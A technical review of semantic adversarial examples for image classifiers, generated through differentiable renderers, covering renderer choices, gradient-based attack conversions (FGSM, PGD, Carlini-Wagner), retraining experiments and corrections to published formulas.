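# Semantic adversarial examples from differentiable renderers, and their use as training data for image classifiers

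## What a semantic adversarial example is and how the idea arose

A semantic adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong after a physically meaningful change to the scene, such as rotating the object or moving the light, that does not change the true label. Researchers make these images with a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a picture from a numerical description of a scene and computes the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the description. They use the images to find where a classifier fails, and add them to its training data in the hope that it will fail less often.

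An image classifier is a function F that takes an image x (a long list of pixel values) and returns a label, such as "car" or "boat". The label depends on the classifier's weights, typically millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In training, F assigns a probability to every label, and a loss function converts the probability of the correct label into a penalty. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights, changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

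A pixel attack applies the same calculation to the image. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss until the label flips. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes this as a search for the smallest change δ, under a chosen measure of size, that gives x + δ a different label from x. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label, such as a yield sign in place of a stop sign. The change can be too faint for a person to notice because each pixel needs to raise the loss only slightly when the effects of tens of thousands of pixels add up.

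### From pixels to scenes

Write θ for the scene parameters, the numbers that describe the scene: the object's pose, the positions of the vertices that make up its surface, the lighting, the camera. Write R for the renderer, so that R(θ) is the finished image and F(R(θ)) is the classifier's answer. A semantic adversarial example, or "counterexample" for short, is an image R(θ + π), where π is a small change to the parameters such that

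F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ))

and the true label is the same before and after. Robustness is the absence of such a π. Fix an attack budget ε, the largest change that an attack may make. The classifier is semantically robust at θ if F(R(θ + π)) = F(R(θ)) for every permitted π no larger than ε. A single counterexample refutes that. A search that comes back empty doesn't establish it, since the search may simply have been weak.

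The inequality alone is not quite enough. It compares two of the classifier's answers without checking either against the true label, so the original answer has to be right, or else the "attack" might be correcting a mistake. The formula also doesn't ensure that the true label stays the same. If the vertices of a car move far enough, the object is no longer a car, so the experimenter has to keep π within sensible limits. Because θ combines angles, distances and brightnesses, which have no natural common scale, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as "small", a decision that pixel attacks mostly avoid.

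Suppose a car is turned by five degrees. One number in θ changes by about 0.09 radians, and everybody still sees a car. But the car's outline shifts against the background and the highlights slide along its doors, which changes thousands of pixels, some of them drastically. A pixel attack limited to faint changes could never produce such a large difference, and no turn of the car could produce the faint speckle of a pixel attack. The two searches therefore cover different sets of images, and the sets differ enormously in size. As Dreossi and colleagues point out, a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values, while a useful description of a road scene may need only a dozen or so numbers.

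The argument for searching the smaller space is that pixel changes seldom correspond to anything in the world, while odd poses and odd lighting do occur. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested the first claim in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*. They put a differentiable renderer in front of two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, and picked 255 rendered objects that the classifiers labelled correctly with high confidence. Pixel attacks succeeded on all 255. For each attacked image, they then searched for settings of the lighting, material and surface normals (the direction in which each visible point of the surface faces) that would render roughly the same picture and still fool the classifier. They found none for any of the 255, and concluded that pixel adversaries are often "inauthentic". They allow that a stronger optimiser might have done better, and they held the camera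 still throughout, so the result doesn't show that pixel changes never have a physical explanation, only that they seldom do.

The same paper contains an early gradient search through a renderer. When Zeng and colleagues attacked the physical parameters directly, they succeeded on 92.55% of the images with either network, though the visible change had to be roughly twice as large as in a pixel attack. That rate somewhat overstates the method's success, because most of it came from changing surface normals. Changing normals alone succeeded on 89% and 88% of the images on the two networks, compared with 38% and 18% for lighting alone and 22% and 4% for material alone. The normals are stored as a map with one entry per pixel, so adjusting each entry separately is fairly close to a pixel attack, and the resulting surface may not match any real object. Zeng and colleagues also capped the intensity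 change at every pixel, which rules out changes as conspicuous as rotating the object.

### Sampling and gradient search, 2017 to 2019

The phrase "semantic adversarial deep learning" comes from a 2018 paper by Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, which draws more on engineering verification than on computer vision. They objected that pixel attacks ignore what the classifier is used for. As an example, they took an automatic emergency braking system whose camera feeds a neural network, and varied a car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the image. In one misclassified image the car was too far away to be a hazard, but in another it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that the error could violate the safety requirement. They proposed putting natural changes like these first, while accepting that security engineers still have to consider arbitrary pixel changes.

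*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* also reports a small retraining experiment, in which a network had to detect a cow on the road in a driving simulator. The network was trained on 800 road images, with another 200 for validation, and reached 95% accuracy, but the search still found positions, orientations and colours of the cow that led to a collision. Dreossi and colleagues added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network in two ways. Both new networks scored about 92% on validation images, but the car still hit the cow with either one. The collisions were slower because the networks detected the cow earlier and braking began sooner.

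Later work on rendering mostly stopped considering the whole system, but *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) still does. It describes a search over an abstract semantic space with a similarity measure, and counts an input as adversarial only if it makes the surrounding system violate its specification. The definition above is looser and counts any input that gets a wrong label. That makes experiments far easier to run, but it includes harmless errors along with dangerous ones.

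*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) appeared in the same month but used the phrase in a different sense. They shifted the hue and saturation of small photographs from CIFAR10, a standard ten-class dataset, without using a renderer or changing the brightness. The VGG16 network classified 5.7% of the recoloured images correctly. A person can still recognise the object, so the label remains correct, but a real photograph is unlikely to show a bright purple frog. "Semantic" here means only that the image keeps its meaning, whereas the work on renderers also requires the change to have a physical cause.

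The retraining work descends directly from a third paper from 2018, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, by Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues. It proposed adding to a training set only those new images that the current model gets wrong. Its simple image generator pasted cars from a library of 36 onto one of 35 road backgrounds. Fourteen numbers controlled the choice of background and cars, the cars' positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the program placed the cars, it could label every image correctly and automatically.

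The model was SqueezeDet, an object detector, which is a network that draws a box around each object and names it. Dreossi and colleagues trained it on 1,500 generated images. On 750 ordinary test images, its precision (the share of its boxes that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects it finds) were both above 98%. They then chose new settings of the 14 numbers, rendered an image from each, and kept the images on which the detector failed. They chose the settings without gradients, using one of three methods: uniform random sampling, a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling, or the cross-entropy method, which shifts its sampling towards settings that have already caused failures. On failures found by uniform random sampling, precision fell to 62% and recall to 74%. On those found by the cross-entropy method, precision fell to 37% and recall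 to 49%.

Next they added 750 of these failures to the training set and tested on others. The table gives the gain, averaged over five test sets of counterexamples.

| Images added to the training set | Gain in precision (points) | Gain in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops, flips and blurs | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 16.1 | 14.6 |
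| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 16.1 | 6.2 |

Counterexamples worked much better than the usual crops and flips. The comparison lacks a run with 750 new images from the same generator that the model had not failed on, so one can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing failures and how much from more varied pictures of cars.

A further difficulty, which recurs throughout this literature, is that these are fixed counterexamples. The test images are made once, against the original model, and then reused to grade the retrained ones. A harder test uses regenerated counterexamples, which come from a new search against the retrained model itself. Dreossi and colleagues partly did this by repeating the whole cycle. They still found failures in the second and third rounds, and the retrained detectors scored badly on them, which is unavoidable when the test images are chosen because the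 detector fails on them. The search times are more informative. Finding failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on a fourth round after more than 50 hours, because failures were getting rarer. Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly over the same rounds.

They also recorded the settings behind each failure and found patterns, such as missed white cars driving away on forest roads. Narrowing the search to these patterns raised the number of failures per 10,000 tries from 103 to 329. *VERIFAI* (2019) turned the scheme into a general toolkit, still based on sampling.

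A yield of about one in a hundred is the practical reason to use gradients. A sampler must render an image and run the model to evaluate each setting, whereas a gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises from the current setting. Computing that gradient requires a differentiable renderer, which the cut-and-paste generator was not. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, dates the first such attacks to 2019, but Zeng and colleagues first posted their paper two years earlier. Work in the area certainly grew in 2019. According to the survey, Liu and colleagues propagated gradients to the vertices and the lighting, Xiao and colleagues perturbed meshes to fool detectors as well as classifiers, and Alcorn and colleagues showed how much unfamiliar poses alone can impair a model's performance.

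### The 2019 study and its 2020 revision

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019) combined the two lines of work in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, using gradients to search for adversarial examples and then retraining on the ones they found. Jha and Seshia co-wrote the paper, and its first version again targeted SqueezeDet on road scenes, this time from VKITTI, a set of computer-generated street images. The software inferred a scene description from an existing image, then redrew the image with changes to the cars' colour, position, rotation or shape, or to the weather or foliage. In the main results, mean average precision, a standard summary score for detectors, fell by 28 points, and retraining recovered 15 points.

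In 2020 they rewrote the paper under a new title and shifted its focus from detection to classification. The targets are now VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs; only the final layer was new. The renderer directly draws objects from ShapeNet, a public library of 3-D models, and the pipeline then blends them with a background. The experimenter starts with θ, so nobody has to infer it from a picture. The adjustable parameters are the pose, the vertices and the lighting.

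The dataset has 12 classes, from airplanes to trashcans, with 12,843 training images, 1,835 validation images and 3,670 test images. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images, is 98.6% for VGG-16 and 99.7% for ResNet-50. The classes are very uneven in size. Cars and airplanes make up 63% of the test images, while there are only 15 mailboxes and 25 towers. Overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on cars and airplanes, and misclassifying one mailbox lowers the accuracy for that class by almost seven percentage points.

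Jain and colleagues augment the training set by replacing half of its images with counterexamples made from them. They claim from these experiments that augmentation improves generalisation, that it makes the classifier more robust to semantic changes, and that the counterexamples transfer between models. If generalisation means doing better on unaltered images from the same set, the first claim is hard to reconcile with the clean accuracy, since ResNet-50 has only 0.3 points left to gain, so the claim must concern altered images or new kinds of image. Tests of the second claim could give quite different results on fixed and on regenerated counterexamples. The third could mean that an image made to fool one network also fools another, or that it makes good training data for another, and evidence for the former doesn't establish the latter.

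## Choosing the scene, its adjustable parameters and the renderer

To attack a scene, an experimenter needs the slope of the classifier's loss with respect to a scene parameter, such as the angle of a car. The classifier provides one part of this, the slope with respect to each pixel, as in a pixel attack. The renderer must provide the other, the rate at which each pixel changes as the car turns. Ordinary renderers, such as those that games and film studios use, don't compute that rate, and adding it is difficult.

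A scene description contains meshes (surfaces made of small triangles), a material for each surface, lights and a camera. For each pixel, the renderer finds which triangle is visible and then calculates how much light that triangle sends towards the camera. This second step, shading, is in principle an integral, which *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) writes out before simplifying. The integral adds up the light reaching a point from every direction, weighted by the angle at which the light strikes and the share that the material reflects towards the camera. Some of that light has already bounced off other surfaces, so the full integral takes a lot of computation. Rasterisation, the fast method used in most games, typically counts only light that travels straight from the source to the surface and then to the camera. A ray tracer follows many random light paths, including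 bounces, and averages the results, which takes longer but looks more realistic.

### What goes wrong at an edge

Shading is fairly easy to differentiate, because a triangle that tilts slightly becomes slightly brighter or darker. The first step, deciding what is visible, is harder to differentiate.

Suppose a car has brightness 0.8, the road behind it has brightness 0.2, and the renderer samples each pixel only at its centre. As the car slides to the right, its front edge crosses one pixel. The pixel stays at 0.2 until the edge reaches its centre, then jumps to 0.8 and stays there. The derivative of the pixel's brightness with respect to the car's position is zero before and after the jump, and undefined at the jump. The attacker therefore can't use the gradient to decide how to move the car, even though moving it changes the picture.

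Checking more points in each pixel doesn't help. With 100 points, the pixel climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 in small steps as the edge crosses it, and a plot of the values would show a slope of about 0.6 per pixel width. But software that differentiates the calculation takes the slope at each point separately and averages the results. Each of those slopes is still zero, so their average is too.

The missing part matters most for pose, because a naive gradient leaves out the whole movement of a turning car's outline.

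### Ways to get a usable gradient

OpenDR, which Loper and Black published in 2014, draws the picture in the ordinary way and then estimates the derivatives from the finished image. Where the car's edge lies between a pixel at 0.8 and a neighbour at 0.2, it uses the difference to estimate how the pixel would change if the edge moved. This restores a signal at the outline. The main drawback seems to be memory use. Liu and colleagues report that OpenDR ran out of memory on problems with more than 3,500 variables, which would be a mesh of fewer than 1,200 vertices if every coordinate can move. They were promoting a competing renderer, so the comparison deserves some caution. They do credit OpenDR with accurate derivatives, although the title of its own paper calls it "approximate".

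The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2018) also leaves the rendered image unchanged, but replaces the jump in a pixel's value with a ramp when it computes gradients. If an edge would have to travel three pixel widths to reach a pixel's centre and raise its value from 0.2 to 0.8, the ramp has a slope of 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2. The gradient is therefore nonzero before the edge arrives, which is useful in a search. The method also takes little compute, and attackers have used this renderer both to deform meshes and to paint camouflage on cars. Liu and colleagues object to two of its approximations: the gradient is for a slightly different image from the one the classifier receives, and the shading model is simple.

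Redner, a ray tracer that Li and colleagues published in 2018, computes the missing part directly. The average brightness of a pixel does have a proper slope, and it splits into two pieces:

slope of the pixel = average slope of the shading inside it + (brightness difference across the edge × speed of the edge × length of the edge inside the pixel)

In the example, the car's shading doesn't change, so the first piece is zero. The second is (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 × 1 = 0.6, which is the right answer. Random points inside a pixel almost never land exactly on an edge, so Redner takes a second set of random samples along the edges, a method called edge sampling. The resulting gradients are right on average and cover camera, geometry, materials and lighting. They are noisy because they come from random samples, and slow to compute because the software has to find the edges. Unlike the ramp's slope, the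 exact slope doesn't reflect an edge that is still outside the pixel.

Jain and colleagues chose Redner for their classification experiments. Redner draws only the object. The background is a flat picture, so it doesn't turn with the camera, and the object doesn't cast a shadow on it or pick up light from it.

Liu and colleagues went the other way and made the scene simple enough to differentiate by hand. They assume that surfaces are matte, meaning that they reflect light equally in all directions; that light reaches the camera after a single bounce; and that the sources are so distant that the light is the same everywhere on the object. Incoming light then depends only on direction, and they describe it with spherical harmonics, a family of smooth patterns on a sphere that play the part that sine waves play in describing a sound. They use 49 patterns. The brightness of a point with surface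 normal n becomes

I = ρ × (U₁w₁(n) + U₂w₂(n) + … + U₄₉w₄₉(n))

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, each U is the strength of one lighting pattern, and each w is a known function of the normal. The slope with respect to U₁ is simply ρ × w₁(n). Brightness is a straight-line function of the lighting, so that slope holds however far the lighting moves.

A search usually needs fewer than ten steps and takes a few seconds, and the renderer can handle more than 100,000 variables. Zeng and colleagues, who used a neural network trained to imitate rendering, needed 12 minutes on average for each example. The smooth patterns also keep the lighting plausible, because they can't represent pinstripes or tiny bright spots. The first two orders of patterns are enough to reproduce the brightness of matte objects to within about 1%.

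These assumptions, however, exclude shadows, highlights that slide along a car door, and the effects of edges. Liu and colleagues ignore changes in visibility, arguing that an infinitesimal movement doesn't cause any. The same reasoning gave zero in the example of the sliding car. Ignoring these changes doesn't affect the gradient for lighting, since changing a distant light moves no outline, and it probably has little effect for very small movements of vertices. For pose, it would remove the most important part of the gradient. Liu and colleagues suggest adding derivatives of visibility in later work.

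### Scenes learned from photographs

Unlike the four renderers, a radiance field doesn't need somebody to supply a 3-D model. It is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. Software trains it until its pictures match photographs of the scene taken from known positions. To draw a pixel, the renderer steps along a line from the camera and blends the colours along it, giving more weight to denser points. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large collection of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity, and blends their colours. Density and opacity fade out gradually, so pixels change smoothly as the camera moves. Getting gradients takes little extra work, because the fitting to photographs already depends on them.

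The camera is the natural thing to attack with such a model. In their survey, Hull and colleagues describe ViewFool, a 2022 attack that fits a radiance field to 100 images of each object and then searches for viewpoints that fool a classifier; later work trains on such viewpoints. They also describe an attack on face recognition that optimises camera rotation through a radiance field. Other changes are harder because, in the basic versions of both methods, the learned colours already include the light that was falling on the scene, so there is no separate lamp to move, and a car is a region of density with no vertices. An attack called TT3D converts a radiance field into a mesh, but Hull and colleagues report that the computation needed for optimisation limited how far it could scale. Each new object also needs its own images and fitting.

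### Starting from an existing image

The first version of Jain and colleagues' study redrew street images using a system called 3D-SDN (Yao and colleagues, 2018). Its networks convert an image into a map of what each region shows, codes for its texture, and the position and shape of each car. A generative network then produces the new image from the altered values. Experimenters can use this system on images that came without a 3-D description, but only if they resemble VKITTI's computer-generated streets, since the networks were trained entirely on those.

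The system needed changes before it could be used for attacks. Its branches for semantics, geometry and texture had been trained separately, and several routine image operations between them, such as rescaling, blocked the gradient. Jain and colleagues rewrote those operations in differentiable form and improved the method for filling the hole that a car leaves when it moves. They still had to stop each attack after six steps, because further steps produced unintelligible images.

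A subtler problem is that the network leaves artefacts, or small distortions, in the image even when nobody changes anything, and a detector trained on clean images might fail on them. An experimenter who rotated a car, re-rendered the scene and saw the detector fail couldn't tell whether the rotation or the artefacts caused the failure. Jain and colleagues therefore passed all 6,339 training images through 3D-SDN without changing any parameters, retrained the whole detector on the results for 24,000 steps, and then attacked the retrained detector. Because it had been trained on thousands of these unaltered images, the artefacts they contain can't easily explain a later fall in its score.

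This control is worth using in any attack through an imperfect renderer, but it doesn't account for the patches of road filled in where cars used to be. These patches appear only in attacked images, so the retrained detector was not trained on them. Every combination of changes that did serious damage involved moving the cars, so the filling could have caused some of that damage. A second control could test this by moving cars at random by the same distance and measuring how far the score falls.

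If the subject has no usable 3-D model, a learned image generator can replace the renderer. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that classifies photographs of faces as male or female. They used two generators, Fader Networks and AttGAN, which redraw a face with attributes such as eyeglasses, age and nose shape made stronger or weaker. The attribute values are inputs to the generator and serve as θ, so the attack can adjust them using gradients backpropagated through the generator.

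With one adjustable attribute, the gradient attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 52% for eyeglasses, 35% for age and 14% for nose shape. With three at once, accuracy fell to between 1% and 3%. Trying ten random settings and keeping the most damaging was far weaker in those cases, leaving accuracy at 81% or more. With AttGAN and five attributes, however, random settings cut accuracy to 32.8%, while the gradient attack left it at 70.4%. With six attributes the two were about level. Following the gradient through a generator evidently does not always find the most damaging settings.

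Labels are also less reliable with a generator than with a renderer. A car mesh is still the same car after it is rotated, but a generator has no underlying object, only correlations learned from its training photographs. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate attributes perfectly, so changing the nose may change other features too. One of the attributes in the AttGAN attack is a moustache, and when the classifier's task is to tell men from women, adding a moustache comes close to changing the correct label.

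### Which numbers to adjust

Even with a fully differentiable renderer, researchers must choose which scene parameters to vary. An object's pose takes about six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Jain and colleagues use "pose" more narrowly, to mean the angle from which the camera views the object. Liu and colleagues describe lighting with 147 numbers, 49 for each of three colour channels. They found it harder to fool the classifier with a daylight model that has only three parameters (the cloudiness of the air and two angles for the sun). A mesh has three numbers for every vertex. To give the attack more freedom, Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes until each had more than 10,000 vertices, and so over 30,000 numbers.

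Adjusting more parameters makes failures easier to find but harder to interpret. When one corner of a triangle moves slightly out of the triangle's plane, the surface normal tilts, and it tilts twice as far if the triangle is half as high. In a finely divided mesh, movements far too small to alter the outline can therefore change the shading almost triangle by triangle. The attack then becomes more like a pixel attack, as it did with Zeng and colleagues' surface normals. An attack that adjusts only the six pose parameters can't change the shading in this way, and a person can use one sentence to describe a failure it causes.

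The parameters have no common scale, so each kind also needs its own limit. Liu and colleagues capped the change in each lighting coefficient at 0.1 and the displacement of each vertex at 0.002 along any axis. In one of their attacks on VGG-16, Jain and colleagues allowed a change of up to 1.0 in pose and 0.05 in the vertices. For ResNet-50 they kept the vertex limit and raised the pose limit to 3.0. They measure pose in radians when they sample it at random. If the same unit applies here, the pose limits are about 57 degrees for VGG-16 and 172 degrees, nearly a half-turn, for ResNet-50. Because these limits differ by a factor of three, the two networks' accuracies under attack are not a valid comparison of their robustness.

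With 3D-SDN, the step sizes ranged from 0.01 for a car's position and rotation to 0.25 for the weather. Larger steps distorted the cars until they no longer looked like vehicles. For both renderers, Jain and colleagues chose the values by having three people inspect the images independently. In the street scenes, they also kept the changes small enough to reuse the original labels, which include a box around each car. Judging by eye is a sensible way to keep the true label fixed, but budgets set this way can't be compared between papers, even when both rotate the same kind of object.

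To choose which kinds of parameter to change together, Jain and colleagues tried all 63 combinations of the six kinds in 3D-SDN, with 50 images for each, and settled on position, rotation and mesh.

### What the tools of 2025 make possible

The standard renderer for this work is now Mitsuba 3, a differentiable ray tracer with a Python interface. Nder and Hedna (2025), in *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems*, used it to build 5,910 scenes of a lorry trailer that was empty, half-loaded or full. At each step they picked a scene, put a printed patch on a random surface visible to the camera, rendered the scene, and used the gradient to change the patch's colours. The finished patches made the classifier call an empty trailer full in 84.94% of cases. When they instead pasted the patch onto a finished picture, with the right perspective but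 no shadows or reflected light, the rate was 26.51%. Making a full trailer look empty was harder, with success rates of 30.32% for rendered patches and 10.11% for pasted ones. Modelling the light properly therefore gave large gains, but only in simulation, since nobody printed a patch and photographed it.

Mitsuba has no traffic, pedestrians or complex weather, and the game engines that have them don't supply gradients. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) presents UNDREAM as the first framework to combine the two. Unreal Engine 5, a game engine, renders the scene, and the target network processes the image. UNDREAM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels and passes it to Mitsuba, which holds a matching copy of the object and camera and converts the pixel gradient into a change of texture.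 Unreal then uses the new texture in the next round. Mitsuba's gradients describe its own rendering of the object, not Unreal's, so the method relies on the two renderings matching fairly closely.

UNDREAM lets a user set rain, darkness or the camera's path by hand, but the attack itself changes only the texture. In a demonstration on one detector, accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5% when the attack could use any colours. Mean average precision fell from 100 to 14.3 according to the results table, although the text gives 6.9.

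In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) use two renderers to make a single image. A differentiable renderer draws the painted panels of a car, a realistic one draws the rest of the car and the street, and a mask combines the two outputs. They argue that differentiable renderers sacrifice realism to provide gradients. This is true of the fast rasterisers used in earlier camouflage work, but much less so of ray tracers such as Redner and Mitsuba, whose main drawback is that they are slow. Their attack, too, optimises only the texture.

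Among the attacks that Hull and colleagues surveyed, 15 change texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 lighting and 1 the camera or other sensor. They attribute the focus on texture to history, since the first attacks were on flat images, and the neglect of lighting to a lack of tools that control it realistically across a whole scene. Texture is probably also popular because repainting a surface avoids the hardest part of differentiable rendering, which is handling edges that move, and because an attacker can print the result and stick it on a real car. The tools have improved a great deal since 2019, but mainly for deliberately deceiving classifiers. Much less of that effort has gone into finding the ordinary poses and lighting in which classifiers fail without an attacker.

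| What the attack changes | Suitable renderer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pose or camera angle of a 3-D model | Redner or another differentiable ray tracer | Slow, with noisy gradients |
| Mesh shape, when speed matters | Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | Approximate gradients and simple shading |
| Distant lighting on matte objects | Analytic renderer with spherical harmonics | No shadows, highlights or edge gradients |
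| Viewpoint on an object known only from photographs | Radiance field or Gaussian splats | New fitting for each object; lighting fixed |
| Cars in an existing street image | 3D-SDN | Artefacts, which call for a re-rendering control |
| Attributes of a face or other subject without a 3-D model | Learned image generator | The true label may change |
| Texture in a realistic, moving scene | UNDREAM | No gradients for pose or lighting |

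## Turning a pixel attack into an attack on scene parameters

If the renderer is differentiable, an experimenter can use the chain rule alone to turn the classifier's pixel gradient into a gradient for the scene parameters.

Take one scene parameter θⱼ, such as the yaw of a car (its rotation about a vertical axis). A slight turn changes many pixels, and each changed pixel alters the loss a little. For very small turns these effects add up:

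∂ℓ/∂θⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂x₁)(∂x₁/∂θⱼ) + (∂ℓ/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂θⱼ) + … + (∂ℓ/∂xₙ)(∂xₙ/∂θⱼ)

In each product, the classifier supplies the left factor and the renderer supplies the right one. Every parameter has its own sum. To write all the sums at once, arrange the renderer's slopes in a table J, the Jacobian, with one row per pixel value and one column per parameter. Each sum multiplies one column of J by the pixel gradient, entry by entry, so the full list is

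g(θ) = J(θ)ᵀ ∇ₓℓ(R(θ), y)

Here y is the correct label, ∇ₓℓ is the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, and the raised T means that the rows and columns of J are swapped. Jain and colleagues build all their attacks on this product and assume nothing about R except that it is differentiable.

Software doesn't need to build J, which would have about 4.5 billion entries for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image and a mesh with 30,000 vertex coordinates. Backpropagation, which carries the loss gradient back through the classifier's layers, continues through the renderer and produces g directly.

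The chain can include more steps. Liu and colleagues go from pixels to surface normals to vertices, because in their shading model moving a vertex changes the brightness only by tilting the triangles around it. Blending an object with a flat background adds another step. Each pixel near the outline is part object and part background, and the proportions change as the object turns. Code that treated those proportions as fixed would lose much of the edge signal that Redner is designed to compute.

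### Converting the standard attacks

Jain and colleagues give a recipe of three rules for converting any attack that adds a change δ to an image. For a renderer that starts from θ, the rules are:

- Replace the pixel change δ with a parameter change π.
- Replace the altered image x + δ with the rendered image R(θ + π).
- Use the chain rule wherever the attack needs a gradient.

The simplest attack to convert is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels near the original image. Each pixel then changes the loss by its slope times the change in its value. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best attack moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which depends only on the sign of the slope.

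The same argument works for a scene, and it allows a different limit αⱼ for each parameter. The best change to θⱼ is αⱼ times the sign of gⱼ, and the loss should rise by about

α₁|g₁| + α₂|g₂| + … + α_d|g_d|

where d is the number of parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues trace the power of pixel attacks to the length of this kind of sum. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of m, the output can shift by εmn, which grows with n however small ε is. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that one network, GoogLeNet, gave to a photograph. A pose has only a few numbers, so each must move a long way to have the same effect.

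A straight line is a good approximation only near the starting point, so it is better to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this iterative form of FGSM for pixels, clipping every pixel after each step so that it stays within ε of its original value. Jain and colleagues' semantic version does not clip, so the step size and the number of steps together limit how much the scene parameters can change.

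Projected gradient descent is closely related. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, allow any permitted set of changes. If a step leaves that set, the projection, written Π, moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The attack raises the loss in spite of its name, because it performs descent on the negative of the loss. With ℓ as the usual penalty on the correct label, the three attacks are:

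| Attack | Applied to pixels | Applied to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y)) | θ′ = θ + α sign(g(θ)) |
| Iterative FGSM | xₖ₊₁ = clip[xₖ + α sign(∇ₓℓ(xₖ, y))] | θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α sign(g(θₖ)) |
| Projected gradient descent | xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α sign(∇ₓℓ(xₖ, y))] | θₖ₊₁ = Π[θₖ + α sign(g(θₖ))] |

In the 2020 version of their study, Jain and colleagues drop the sign from the last attack and step by α × g(θₖ). This makes the choice of units much more important. Suppose an experimenter switches from radians to degrees but keeps the same α. A signed step becomes 57 times smaller, because it now moves α degrees instead of α radians. An unsigned step becomes about 3,300 times smaller, because the slope per degree is also 57 times smaller than the slope per radian. This problem doesn't arise with pixels, because they all share one unit.

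The Carlini-Wagner attack works differently, by looking for the smallest change that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the requirement that the classifier must give the altered image a chosen wrong label t. Optimisers handle such a yes-or-no requirement badly, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty and minimise

‖δ‖ + c × max(highest score of any class except t − score of t, 0)

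where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and c sets the weight of the penalty. The scores are the raw outputs of the network, before it converts them into probabilities. The penalty disappears once t has the highest score, and from then on only the size of the change matters. Applying the three rules, and accepting any wrong label instead of one in particular, gives

‖π‖ + c × max(score of y − highest score of any other class, 0)

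with all the scores computed on R(θ + π). Carlini and Wagner didn't study this untargeted form. They regard it as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result.

### A scene with two parameters and two pixels

The following invented example, which comes from none of these papers, is small enough to work by hand. The scene has a yaw a, in radians, and a light of strength L. The renderer draws two pixels, x₁ = L cos a and x₂ = L sin a. The classifier is right as long as its margin is positive, where

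margin = x₁ − 1.2x₂ − 0.3

At a = 0.2 and L = 1 the pixels are 0.980 and 0.199, and the margin is 0.44. Let the loss be minus the margin, so that raising the loss pushes the classifier towards an error. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two pixels are then −1 and 1.2. The chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂a = (−1)(−L sin a) + (1.2)(L cos a) = 0.199 + 1.176 = 1.375

∂ℓ/∂L = (−1)(cos a) + (1.2)(sin a) = −0.980 + 0.238 = −0.742

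The attack should therefore increase the yaw and dim the light. Signed steps of 0.15 in a and 0.05 in L give:

| Steps taken | a | L | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.03 |

The classifier makes an error after two steps. The straight-line estimate for the first step is a fall of 0.15 × 1.375 + 0.05 × 0.742 = 0.243, close to the actual fall of 0.240. The estimate becomes less accurate as the attack continues. Once a passes about 0.69, dimming the light helps the classifier, so the attack would have to brighten it instead. An iterative attack can change direction because it recomputes the gradient at each step, but a single large step cannot.

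### Corrections to the printed formulas

Attacks coded directly from the appendix of the 2020 version will raise the score of the correct class, because the formulas for iterative FGSM and gradient descent contain a mistake. Jain and colleagues define ℓ as the raw score of the correct class and then add its gradient. In the two-pixel example, this mistake turns the car to a = 0.05, brightens the light to L = 1.05 and raises the margin from 0.44 to 0.69, which moves the classifier further from an error.

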